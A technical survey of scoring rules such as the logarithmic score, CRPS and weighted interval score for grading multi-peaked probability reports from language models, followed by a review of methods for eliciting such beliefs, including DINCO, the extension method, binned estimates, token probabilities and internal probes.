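The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) both give a model its best average result when it reports its whole belief, however many peaks the belief has. But the logarithmic score heavily penalizes reporting the bridge belief as one normal curve, while the CRPS penalizes it fairly little, so the logarithmic score is the better main score for testing reports with several peaks. However, it enormously penalizes a model that gives the true answer almost no probability, and a few of these penalties can dominate the overall result of a test.

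### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule takes a reported distribution and the true answer and gives a number, with lower numbers usually counting as better. Let S(P, y) be the score of report P when the true answer is y, and let S(P, Q) be its average when the answers come from distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if

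S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. Someone who believes Q then can't expect to gain by reporting anything else.

Some natural-looking scores aren't proper. Suppose a model's score is the probability it reported for the right answer, and its actual probabilities for the year a bridge opened are 60% for 1874 and 40% for 1891. Reporting those probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but reporting 100% for 1874 averages 0.6, so the model does best by leaving out its second candidate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) makes the same objection to this linear score for continuous quantities, where it leads forecasters to exaggerate their peaks.

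Taking the logarithm removes the problem. The logarithmic score is

log score = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the report gave to the true answer, or the probability density if the quantity is continuous. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If one report scores 0.7 nats better than another, it gave the true answer about twice the probability. In the 60/40 example, an honest report averages 0.67 nats, while false certainty about 1874 has an infinite penalty whenever the answer is 1891.

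The CRPS uses the cumulative distribution F(x), which is the probability that the report gives to x or anything lower:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 below the true answer and 1 from there upwards, so the rule measures the gap between the cumulative curve and a single step at the truth. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the report. The first term is their average distance from the true answer. The second term rewards spread in the report, and without it a forecaster would do best by naming a single value. The CRPS is in the same units as the answer, and it equals the absolute error when the report is a single number.

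### Scoring the bridge belief

The table gives the average scores of four reports about the bridge, assuming that the original belief is calibrated.

| Report | Average log score (nats) | Average CRPS (years) |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge belief itself | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Both components, but with 90% on recall | 3.7 | 19.7 |
| One normal curve with the same mean and variance | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| The recall component alone | 753 | 22.6 |

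The honest report has the best expected score under both rules, because both are proper. Replacing it with the normal curve worsens the log score by 1.5 nats, so the true date typically gets between a fifth and a quarter of the probability it had before. The replacement also raises the CRPS by about 2 years, or 13%.

The two scores rank the second and third reports differently. The report with 90% on recall has both peaks in the right places but puts too much weight on recall, while the normal curve has its only peak in the gap. Under the CRPS, the normal curve beats the two-peaked report once the stated recall weight passes about 82%. Under the logarithmic score, that happens only when the weight passes 99%. Language models are usually overconfident, so a test that used only the CRPS might rank a model's two-peaked reports below a smooth curve, even if their only fault was a weight that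 calibration could correct.

Such disagreements are normal. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, because propriety guarantees only that the true distribution comes first. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives an example with single peaks. The outcomes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters get the center right, but one overstates the spread and the other understates it by the same factor. If that factor is 2, the logarithmic score favors the too-wide forecast, with an average of 1.74 nats against 2.23, while the CRPS favors the too-narrow one, at 0.61 against 0.66. Moskaitis (2010), in *Choosing a scoring rule for verification of forecast probability distributions*, finds that the main difference between the two scores for normal forecasts is that the logarithmic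 score penalizes too-narrow forecasts far more heavily. The two scores treat too-wide forecasts similarly.

### How many forecasts does it take to see the second peak?

Bertossa and colleagues tested both scores on artificial data with two peaks. They drew the outcomes from a mixture of two normal curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with 75% of the weight centered at −3 and 25% at +3. The table shows how the correct forecast, the mixture itself, scores for three possible outcomes.

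| Outcome | Density in the forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (larger peak) | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 (between the peaks) | 0.004 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| +3 (smaller peak) | 0.10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

An outcome of +3 has more than 20 times the probability density of an outcome of 0, but its CRPS is twice as bad. The logarithmic score is better for +3, the more probable outcome.

Bertossa and colleagues then drew 50-member ensembles from the mixture and turned each into a distribution, using either one normal curve or a kernel density estimate, which can have two peaks. They adjusted the center and spread of both versions to get the best score. Showing that the kernel version was better took roughly 70 sets of forecasts with the logarithmic score and more than 16,000 with the CRPS.

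The ratio would differ for other beliefs. If a model reported the exact bridge belief for many comparable bridges, its average advantage over the matched normal curve would reach twice its standard error after roughly 5 questions with the logarithmic score and 25 with the CRPS. The weather experiment was probably difficult in part because the kernel method smoothed the two peaks, which left a smaller difference to detect with either score. The CRPS is usable for a test with a few hundred questions, as long as the models' reports have sharp peaks.

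The choice of score matters more when the score is used to adjust forecasts. In another experiment, Bertossa and colleagues moved both forecast peaks 1.5 units too far left, then looked for the shift and change of spread that gave the best score. Using the logarithmic score brought the kernel version very close to the true distribution, while using the CRPS moved it too far right and made it too wide. The logarithmic score's performance depended on the kind of error introduced, but in further tests the score used to adjust forecasts mattered more than the score used to grade them.

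### The CRPS is best at the median

Du explains why an outcome in the gap can get a good CRPS. In the formula E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, only the first term depends on the outcome y. Moving y slightly to the right takes it further from all the probability on its left and closer to all the probability on its right. The rate of change is therefore

P(X < y) − P(X > y)

which is zero when half the probability lies on each side. For any forecast, the outcome with the best CRPS is the forecast's own median, even if the forecast gives the median no probability at all.

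The median of the bridge belief is about 1875, inside the recall peak, because that peak has more than half the weight. If that peak had only 45% of the weight, the median would be about 1897. The model would then get its best CRPS if the bridge had opened in the gap between the two peaks.

In Du's main example, two forecasts have the same two-peaked shape but different centers. Forecast A is centered on 0, where it has no probability, and forecast B has one of its peaks there. When the outcome is close to 0, A can get the better CRPS. Du adds that if someone used the CRPS to tune the center of such a forecast, and the outcomes were always near 0, they would end up placing the gap between the peaks over the outcomes.

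The CRPS is still proper, because an honest report gets the best average score over many outcomes. In the tuning example, every available forecast is wrong, since each has two peaks and the distribution of outcomes has one. The argument is good evidence that the CRPS can be a poor guide for choosing among wrong forecasts, but it isn't a reason for a model to report dishonestly.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, discusses a similar case with three outcomes. One forecast gives a home win 35%, a draw 30% and an away win 35%, another gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and the match is a draw. The first forecast does better on the ranked probability score, the CRPS for ordered categories, because its probability is balanced around the draw. The two forecasts tie on the logarithmic score because both gave the draw 30%. Constantinou and Fenton had argued that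 the first forecast was better. Wheatcroft replies that one match can't settle this, because the answer depends on the true probabilities of all three results. Du's example also judges forecasts by a single outcome, so the same objection limits what can be concluded from it. In Wheatcroft's simulations, the logarithmic score identified perfect forecasts from fewer matches than the ranked probability score or the Brier score.

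### Should a near miss count?

Gneiting and Raftery take the opposite view from Du. They consider it particularly desirable to give credit for high probabilities close to the true answer when a forecast has several peaks, and the logarithmic score gives no such credit. Koki, Meligkotsidou and Vrontos (2018), in *Forecasting under model uncertainty*, followed this advice. They chose the CRPS because their forecasts of stock-market volatility had several peaks, which arose because the market could be in either of two hidden states.

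Suppose a bridge opened in 1880. One model gives 95% to 1879, another gives 95% to 1800, and both spread the other 5% evenly over two centuries. Both give the true year the same probability, so both get a logarithmic score of about 8.3 nats. But their CRPS values are about 1 year and 74 years, respectively. An editor who only needs a date to within three years could use the first model's answer but not the second's.

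The first model could have avoided this problem by reporting a wider peak. If the dates it recalls are often off by a year, an honest report gives some probability to 1878 and 1880, and the logarithmic score rewards that. Ignoring distance is therefore a smaller fault in a scoring rule when models give their peaks realistic widths than when they name exact years.

The distance between forecast and outcome matters more when larger errors do more harm. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 beds turn out to be needed, the first gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its upper tail is a little heavier. But a hospital that prepared for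 all but the worst 5% of cases would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful. They cite Winkler's view that scores that ignore distance suit questions of inference, while scores that include it suit many decisions. Whether a model really holds two candidate dates is a question of inference, so on this view a score that ignores distance suits it.

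### Very large penalties

The report with only the recall component averages 753 nats because the penalty is so large when the memory is wrong. If the bridge opened in 1930, the penalty is about 1,570 nats. In a test of 1,000 questions, one such answer adds about 1.6 nats to the average, more than the difference between the bridge belief and the matched normal curve. The CRPS for the same answer is about 55 years.

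The model can avoid most of this penalty by giving the kind of report the test is meant to encourage. If it moves just 1% of its probability to the guess component, its penalty for 1930 falls from 1,570 nats to 8.7. The logarithmic score therefore gives a model a very strong incentive to assign some probability to its memory being wrong, but a much weaker one to get that probability right.

Bracher and colleagues describe a similar problem in FluSight, a flu-forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Two of the 26 models they compared from the 2016/2017 season had exceptionally poor logarithmic scores and fairly good CRPS scores, because they got the center about right but gave too little probability to the tails. To avoid infinite penalties, the contest limited the penalty for any one forecast to 10 nats.

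A limit of this kind makes the score improper, because a forecaster can improve their expected score by reporting zero for a very unlikely outcome and moving its probability to likelier ones. With a limit of 10 nats, this works for any outcome that the forecaster gives less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance. For the bridge, this affects roughly the years before 1860 and after 2000, which hold only about 0.2% of the probability, so the distortion is small.

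FluSight's other change was worse. Until the 2018/2019 season, it counted all the probability within a few bins of the true answer, so that forecasts could earn credit for being close. In a test of remembered dates, the same rule with a tolerance of three years could reward false certainty. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to each year from 1871 to 1877. If it reports this honestly and the answer is 1871, only four of its seven years are close enough to count. If it reports certainty in 1874, it gets a perfect score whichever of the seven years is right. Bracher and colleagues point out that the CRPS and its relatives can also give credit for near misses while remaining proper.

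Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, used a gentler method for forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Teams submitted samples from their distributions, and the organizers converted each set to 1,000 samples and sorted them into 11 bins, from 0 deaths to more than 1,000. They added one extra sample to every bin so that no bin had zero probability. These extra samples make the score improper, although Hegre and colleagues attribute this to the binning. Without the extra samples, a logarithmic score for the bins would reward honest bin probabilities but ignore the shape within each bin. The extra samples shift a forecaster's best report by at most about one percentage point.

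### Small samples bias the two scores in opposite directions

When a report consists of samples, its score also depends on how many there are. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2015), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, studied the logarithmic score (which meteorologists call the ignorance score) for normal curves fitted to small ensembles. With five samples drawn from exactly the right distribution, the fitted curve scores on average more than 0.5 nats worse than the distribution itself would. This is because the estimated mean and standard deviation are both uncertain, and an ensemble that happens to be too narrow gets a large penalty.

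This penalty is a reason to spread the members out. By Siegert and colleagues' formulas, the average score for m members is best when the standard deviation is √((m − 1)/(m − 3)) times the true one.

The CRPS has the opposite bias when the samples themselves are the report. The term ½ E|X − X′| then averages over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself at a distance of zero. This multiplies the credit for spread by 1 − 1/m, so ensembles that are too narrow score best. The table shows the best standard deviation for each score when outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

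| Number of samples | Log score of a fitted normal curve | CRPS of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

If someone chose a language model's sampling temperature by scoring five answers per question, they would therefore set it too high with one score and too low with the other. With 50 answers per question, the bias would hardly matter.

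Leaving out the pairs that match a sample with itself corrects the CRPS for any shape of distribution. The correction Siegert and colleagues derived for the logarithmic score works only for fitted normal curves, not for kernel estimates, so it doesn't help with two-peaked reports. Ensemble size can also change a ranking. For European summer temperatures, the uncorrected score ranked a large ensemble based on past climate above a smaller one from a physical model, and the corrected score reversed the order.

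Small samples also weaken the logarithmic score's main advantage. Bertossa and colleagues found that the score needed about 15 ensemble members before it consistently detected the benefit of the kernel version sooner than the CRPS did. A model that states its distribution directly, for example as two dates with weights and widths, avoids all of these problems because nobody has to estimate the curve from a sample.

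### Scoring a list of quantiles

During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters in the US often reported intervals instead of full distributions. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected their forecasts, asked for a median and 11 central intervals, with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. Bracher and colleagues explain how to grade them with the weighted interval score:

WIS = 1/(K + ½) × (½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ)

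Here m is the median, K is the number of intervals, and ISₖ is the interval score for the interval that leaves out a share αₖ of the probability. FermiEval uses the same interval score, with a penalty of 2/αₖ for each unit by which the true value falls outside the interval. The weighted score is proper because central (equal-tailed) intervals are elicitable.

Unlike a single interval, a list this long can show a gap. The 11 intervals and the median give 23 quantiles, most of them 5 percentage points apart. For the bridge belief, the 60% quantile is 1876 and the 65% quantile is 1901, so a reader can see that only 5% of the probability lies between those years.

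The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS, and the approximation improves as one adds more intervals. In the FluSight data, the two scores agreed almost perfectly. The weighted interval score therefore also responds weakly to peaks and gaps, even when the report shows them clearly. One also cannot calculate an exact logarithmic score from quantiles. Bracher and colleagues point out that this would require assumptions about the distribution's shape between the quantiles and, more seriously, beyond the outermost ones, where the largest penalties arise.

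### What to use for numbers and names

A test of remembered dates should use as its main score the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct year, not of a probability density. The correct answers are whole years, so under a density score a model could report a spike at exactly 1874 and, if 1874 was right, raise its score without limit by making the spike thinner.

The test also needs a rule for reports that assign zero probability to the correct year. One option is to mix every report with a 1% share spread evenly over, say, 500 years before scoring it. This limits the penalty to about 10.8 nats. Like the extra samples in the conflict challenge, it shifts a model's best report by at most about one percentage point. Testers should disclose the rule in advance, and if models answer by sampling, each should give the same number of samples.

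The CRPS is a useful second score because an overseer can read it as the expected error in years. If a two-peaked report does better than the model's own single curve on the logarithmic score but worse on the CRPS, the recall weight is a likely cause.

Estimated quantities, such as the liters of paint for the bridge, also require a choice of scale. Du proves that the difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the same on any smooth scale, so it doesn't matter whether a model works in liters or in logarithms of liters. Under the CRPS, changing the scale can change which forecast scores better. In Du's example, switching from wind speed to wind power, which is proportional to the cube of the speed, reverses the ranking of two forecasts for some outcomes.

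An average CRPS can also depend mostly on a few very large quantities. Hegre and colleagues used the CRPS on the number of deaths as their main score. For 2022, one benchmark gave every country the same forecast, based on 20 years of worldwide records, and another used each country's own previous 12 months. The first had the better CRPS (120.3 versus 124.0), but the second did much better on the logarithmic score. A few very deadly wars probably determined the CRPS result. The CRPS should therefore use the logarithm of the quantity when estimates range from single digits to trillions.

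Named answers, such as diagnoses, have no distances between them, so the CRPS doesn't apply. The main alternative to the logarithmic score is the Brier score, which compares each listed probability with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences. It is also proper, and part of its appeal as a training reward is that it never exceeds 2.

The case of the patient who was coughing up blood shows how the two scores differ. The model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. If the patient has tuberculosis, the logarithmic score is 0.92 and the Brier score is 0.54. If the model had put all of the remaining 60% on pneumonia, the logarithmic score would be the same but the Brier score would rise to 0.72. The Brier score therefore depends partly on how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers.

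If the patient has lung cancer, which isn't on the list, the logarithmic score is infinite and the Brier score is 1.34. With 5% on "none of the above", the logarithmic score would be about 3.0. A test of named answers should therefore require that entry and use its probability when the correct answer isn't listed. The logarithmic score can then be the main score for names as well as dates, with the Brier score used to check whether a few confident mistakes decided the result.

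## How can a belief with several peaks be drawn out of a model?

Researchers can ask a model for its alternatives, sample its answers many times, or read its internal probabilities. None of these methods reliably recovers the whole belief. Models asked to describe their own spread of answers often listed alternatives that they rarely gave when sampled, and sampling missed some facts that the models could recognize. For a half-remembered date, the best approach is probably to collect candidates by sampling, ask the model for its confidence in each one separately, and ask for a range in case they are all wrong.

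### Asking for a list of candidates

The simplest method is to prompt for a list of answers with probabilities, including a "none of the above" entry.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compares methods that include a prompt for ten guesses with probabilities. It measures calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The table gives this error in percentage points for two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The last column is the paper's own method, DINCO.

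| Model and questions | One confidence | List of ten guesses | Agreement among ten samples | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 24.0 | 34.1 | 23.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 38.7 | 53.8 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 18.9 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 30.0 | 25.4 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 54.7 | 33.8 | 22.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 40.9 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 8.8 |

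The list beat the single confidence for three models and lost to it for the other three, so listing alternatives doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the models wrote the list's probabilities as numbers, while the single confidence was the probability of "yes" when the researchers asked whether an answer was correct. The figures also measure only the accuracy of the confidence in the main answer, not the accuracy of the probabilities for the second and third candidates, which matters more for a report with several peaks.

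Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that when all the candidates are in one prompt, a model can make its numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, whether or not they reflect its uncertainty. Asking about each candidate in a separate conversation prevents this.

### Asking about each candidate separately

When the researchers did this, the confidences often added up to far more than 100%. In their example, a model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to his being born in 1980 and 60% to 1990. They call this suggestibility, meaning that a claim gains credibility just by appearing in the prompt.

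In a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total confidence across candidate answers had a higher mean and median on the questions the model got wrong. This fits the idea that models are most suggestible where they know least, though the model also gave many wrong answers a confidence near zero.

DINCO, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, corrects for suggestibility in four steps:

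1. The model gives its main answer.
2. It generates alternatives, called distractors. Where possible, the researchers use beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and so finds distinct answers faster than repeated sampling.
3. The model gives a confidence in each answer, in separate conversations.
4. The program divides the confidence in the main answer by the total, if the total is above 100%.

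As a formula,

corrected confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · d(c))

where c₀ is the main answer, f is the stated confidence, and the sum runs over the distractors. The weight u(c) is small if a distractor repeats another one, and d(c) is small if it doesn't contradict the main answer. A separate language model trained to detect contradictions supplies both weights. Without them, the calibration error of the corrected confidence for Qwen3-8B rose from 17 points to 36.

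Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 1874, 60% to 1891 and 30% to 1930. These add up to 180%, so the corrected confidence in 1874 is 90% divided by 180%, or 50%. DINCO then averages this with the share of samples that give the model's main answer, 1874. If that share is 60%, the final confidence is 55%.

The correction also helps with saturation, the bunching of stated confidences near 100%. With Qwen3-8B's original confidences, even the strictest threshold that accepted any answers would have accepted about 24% of the wrong ones. After the correction, nearly every answer had a different confidence, so an overseer could set a useful threshold. DINCO with ten calls to the model was better calibrated than agreement among 100 samples, so collecting more samples wasn't a substitute for the correction.

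DINCO works less well for anyone who can see only a model's text. In that setting, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 16 points. More worryingly, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about 61% of the time, against 79% with access to token probabilities.

DINCO also isn't a complete method for reporting several peaks. Applying the same division to all three dates in the example gives 50%, 33% and 17%, which leaves nothing for any other year. The guess component would disappear unless one of the distractors was broad, such as "some other year after 1900". When the confidences add up to less than 100%, DINCO leaves them unchanged, and the remainder can go to "none of the above".

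### When several answers are correct

Dividing by the total makes sense only if at most one candidate can be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct answers can otherwise get too little confidence. Suppose someone asks a model 20 times to name an over-the-counter headache drug. Six replies name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and two are wrong. Measuring confidence by agreement among the replies gives acetaminophen only 30%, although it is a correct answer.

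The MACE benchmark has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one correct answer to 62% on those with six, but its average confidence based on agreement fell from 51% to 36%. This fall was nearly three times as large as the 8B version's, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them. When the model was asked whether its answer was true, its confidence fell only from 79% to 75%, but 79% was far above its 48% accuracy on the questions with one correct answer.

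Their solution is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the most common one. This works when several answers can be right, as with headache drugs, but it would be a mistake when the answers conflict. If a model gives 1874 half the time and 1891 the other half, the probabilities add up to 100%, but at most one date can be right, so the two dates' chances of being right average at most 50%.

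The samples look the same in both cases, so their frequencies alone can't distinguish the two. One solution is to ask the model whether both answers could be true. If they could, it can give each one its own probability or ask the user what they mean. DINCO's contradiction weight works similarly, since an alternative compatible with the main answer barely lowers the main answer's confidence.

### Splitting the question into cases

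The extension method, used to elicit forecasts from human experts, suits a know-or-guess belief especially well. It is part of SHELF, a set of procedures and software for expert elicitation. In *SHELF*, O'Hagan describes the method as judging one quantity by conditioning on another. If the second quantity has only a few possible values, the result is a mixture, and SHELF lists this version as a way to elicit multimodal distributions.

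An expert estimating the temperature at the edge of the sea ice would first give the probability that the water is frozen over, then describe the likely temperatures separately for if it is and if it isn't. Oakley's *Elicit a mixture distribution using the extension method* documents a tool that fits a curve to each case and records the probabilities of the cases. The expert never has to draw a curve with two peaks, because the peaks come from combining simple judgments about each case.

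For the bridge, the cases are whether the memory is right or wrong. The prompts could run as follows:

1. What year did the bridge open?
2. How likely is that date to be right to within three years?
3. If it is wrong, what range has an 80% chance of containing the true date?

The model's answers provide a recall component, the weight given to it, and a guess component. If the model has two candidate dates, three cases are needed because the first date, the second date or neither could be right.

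Research on language models has concentrated on the second question. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) note in *SelfReflect* that most work on uncertainty attaches a single number to a single answer. It is much less clear how well models can describe what is likely if that answer is wrong. Mentioning 1874 may pull the fallback range towards the nineteenth century. A tester could check for this by asking in a new conversation when bridges of that type usually opened, without mentioning any date. But this new question would miss a rival memory of 1891, so it works better as a check on the original question than as a replacement for it.

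### Asking about every bin

Another method from human forecasting divides the whole range of possible values into bins that don't overlap, and people give the probability that each bin contains the answer (Hu and Simmons, 2019). Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, call these reports subjective probability interval estimates, or SPIES.

The method reduced overprecision, and it kept its advantage with different bin sizes and with wider or narrower total ranges. People who had used it also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% ranges. This suggests that they had been overprecise partly because they hadn't thought about the less likely values, which are hard to ignore when every bin needs a number.

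Bins also show gaps between peaks. With one bin per decade, the bridge belief has 61% of its probability in the 1870s, 1% in the 1880s and 2% in the 1890s, then rises to 6% in each of the 1920s and 1930s. Bins this wide don't show that the recalled date is 1874 rather than 1878. A tester could add a narrow bin around that date, but would have to get the date first.

It's unclear whether the human result applies to language models. If mentioning a claim makes a model more inclined to accept it, mentioning a bin might make the model assign it more probability. Suppose a model gives at least 3% to every bin between 1860 and 2009. With 15 decades, the other bins take up at least 42%, leaving at most 58% for the 1870s. With 30 five-year bins, the others take up at least 87%, leaving at most 13% for the bin containing 1874. Anyone using bins with a language model should therefore try more than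 one bin size.

### Reading the probabilities of the next token

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some companies let users see the highest ones. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer with only a whole number, then used these probabilities to build their sets of the most probable powers of ten.

The table compares these sets with the ranges that GPT-4o-mini gave when asked. Lower interval scores are better.

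| Confidence requested | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage from token probabilities | Score of stated ranges | Score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges were narrower than the spread of answers it might have given, so at least part of its overconfidence came from how it reported its belief. But at the highest confidence level, 99%, ranges built from token probabilities still missed the answer one time in ten instead of one in a hundred. At 90%, they also had a worse interval score than the stated ranges, because the extra width outweighed the gain in coverage. Some of that width may come from filling in the gaps between separate candidate answers before scoring.

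The method takes little compute, but it works this directly only when the whole answer is one token. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) used Llama 2, which writes each digit as a separate token. For the bridge, the first digit would almost certainly be 1, and the probability would split at the second, with about 65% on 8 and 35% on 9. Getting a probability for each year requires following every branch and multiplying the probabilities along it.

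Reasoning causes a more serious problem. If a model has written a paragraph arguing for 1874 and then "so the bridge must have opened in", it will give 1874 with near certainty, however doubtful it was at the start. *Probability is Not Enough* distinguishes a model's uncertainty about a question before any reasoning from its uncertainty about the answer after a particular chain of reasoning. On mathematics problems, the average probability of all the tokens in a reasoning text was badly overconfident, with a calibration error that averaged 42 points across eight open models.

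A tester can avoid this by forbidding reasoning, but Calderon and colleagues found that thinking often helps models recall facts. The tester can instead have the model reason from the beginning many times and pool the final answers, but this is slower and brings back the problems of sampling.

### Probing the model's internal state

Piskorz and colleagues tried to predict a model's spread of answers before it had generated any. For each series of numbers they gave Llama 2 7B to continue, they recorded its internal activity after the last number and sampled 100 continuations. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the internal activity. One part of the probe predicted the order of magnitude, and another predicted the value at that scale.

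On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's samples. A probe trained on a mixture of real datasets did almost as well on new series from the same datasets, at 88.5%. The share fell to 82% on datasets the probe hadn't seen, and to 68% when it was trained only on artificial series. In a related test, a probe for the average answer predicted the next number about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples, so probing can save a lot of computing.

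These coverage figures measure agreement with the model's own samples, not with the truth, so even a perfect quantile probe would reproduce any overconfidence in those samples. The task was to continue a series, so the results are only indirect evidence about remembered dates.

Seven quantiles are too few to show two peaks clearly. For the bridge belief, the 2.5%, 5%, 25% and 50% quantiles would all fall between 1872 and 1875, and the 75%, 95% and 97.5% quantiles would be about 1922, 1959 and 1968. A reader would see a narrow peak and a long tail, but not that the years around 1890 are less likely than those around 1930. More quantiles between 50% and 75% would show this, as would a probe for the weight and width of each component.

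### Sampling can miss an answer the model recognizes

A tester can sample a model's answers to a question without access to its internals, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use each group's share of the answers as its probability. When the answers are names, another language model can check whether two of them are equivalent.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that even a large sample of a model's answers can miss the correct one. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse was or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong.

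They also trained a probe on the models' internal activity, using separate questions, to score how likely an answer was to be correct. When the model hadn't produced the true answer, they added it to the candidates. On about 9% of all questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the true answer had never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the true answer had a low probability.

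An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time. The missing answers were therefore probably rarer than that, so 10 or 50 samples would have little chance of finding them. In the bridge example, a model might recognize 1874 as the right date but generate only dates from the twentieth century. The samples would then lack the recall peak and look like a pure guess.

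One example is a question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had a 76% probability of generating "BMW". The probe gave its highest score to the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in the samples. The shorter "Volvo" did appear, so this is more a case of a badly underweighted answer than a completely missing one.

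The probe often missed the correct answer. The samples included a correct answer for 44% of questions, but the candidate with the highest probe score was correct only 24% of the time, compared with 21% for the models' ordinary answers. The true answer may also have stood out because it was often the only candidate that didn't come from the model. Adding wrong answers from outside the samples would help test this.

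Even so, the result is a reason to collect candidate dates from more than one source. A tester could take them from another model, search results or differently worded questions, then ask the model being tested about each one separately. This is risky without a correction for suggestibility like DINCO's, since the model may accept a date just because someone proposed it.

### Can a model summarize its own answers?

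It would be simpler if a model could describe its whole spread of answers in one reply. Kirchhof and colleagues built a test of this called SelfReflect. Suppose a model gives 1874 in about 60% of its samples, and its summary is "The bridge opened in 1874." The test takes another sampled answer, hides one word and has a second language model guess it, once with the summary as context and once with 50 sampled answers. If the hidden word is the date, the second model gives 1874 a probability of about 60% with the samples and close to 100% with the summary. The larger the difference between the two sets of probabilities, the worse the summary scores.

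The test repeats this for the important words in 50 further answers and averages the differences, so a lower score means a more faithful summary. It scored a good summary better than a bad one 99% of the time, and better than an accurate but incomplete one 93% of the time. It also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 open models on general-knowledge questions. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three kinds of reply.

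| Model | Single most likely answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (a reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 90 |

Asking a model to summarize its possible answers usually produced a less faithful reply than asking for a single answer. A few small models improved, but only by one or two points. When the researchers first sampled answers from the model and put them back into the prompt, nearly all the models wrote better summaries. On one set of questions, where lower scores are better, Qwen 2.5 72B's summaries of its samples scored 88, slightly better than the 90 for summaries written by people.

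Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of samples, and its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones. It had apparently memorized particular summaries without learning to describe its own spread of answers. Reinforcement learning might work better, because it can reward accurate probabilities.

A single answer is a hard baseline to beat. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the same answer in every sample on half of the questions, and for those questions one answer is the best possible summary. Much of the failure seems to come from adding alternatives that the model almost never gives. Even when this model's samples all agreed, its summary contained several different answers 67% of the time, compared with 85% when the samples disagreed. These percentages suggest a weak connection between the summaries and the samples, though Kirchhof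 and colleagues describe them as nearly independent.

A model should be given samples of its own answers before it is asked to summarize them. In tests by Kirchhof and colleagues, this took about three times as long as producing a single answer. The summary will still omit any answer that doesn't appear in the samples. The tests included no models from late 2026, which may describe their own answers better.

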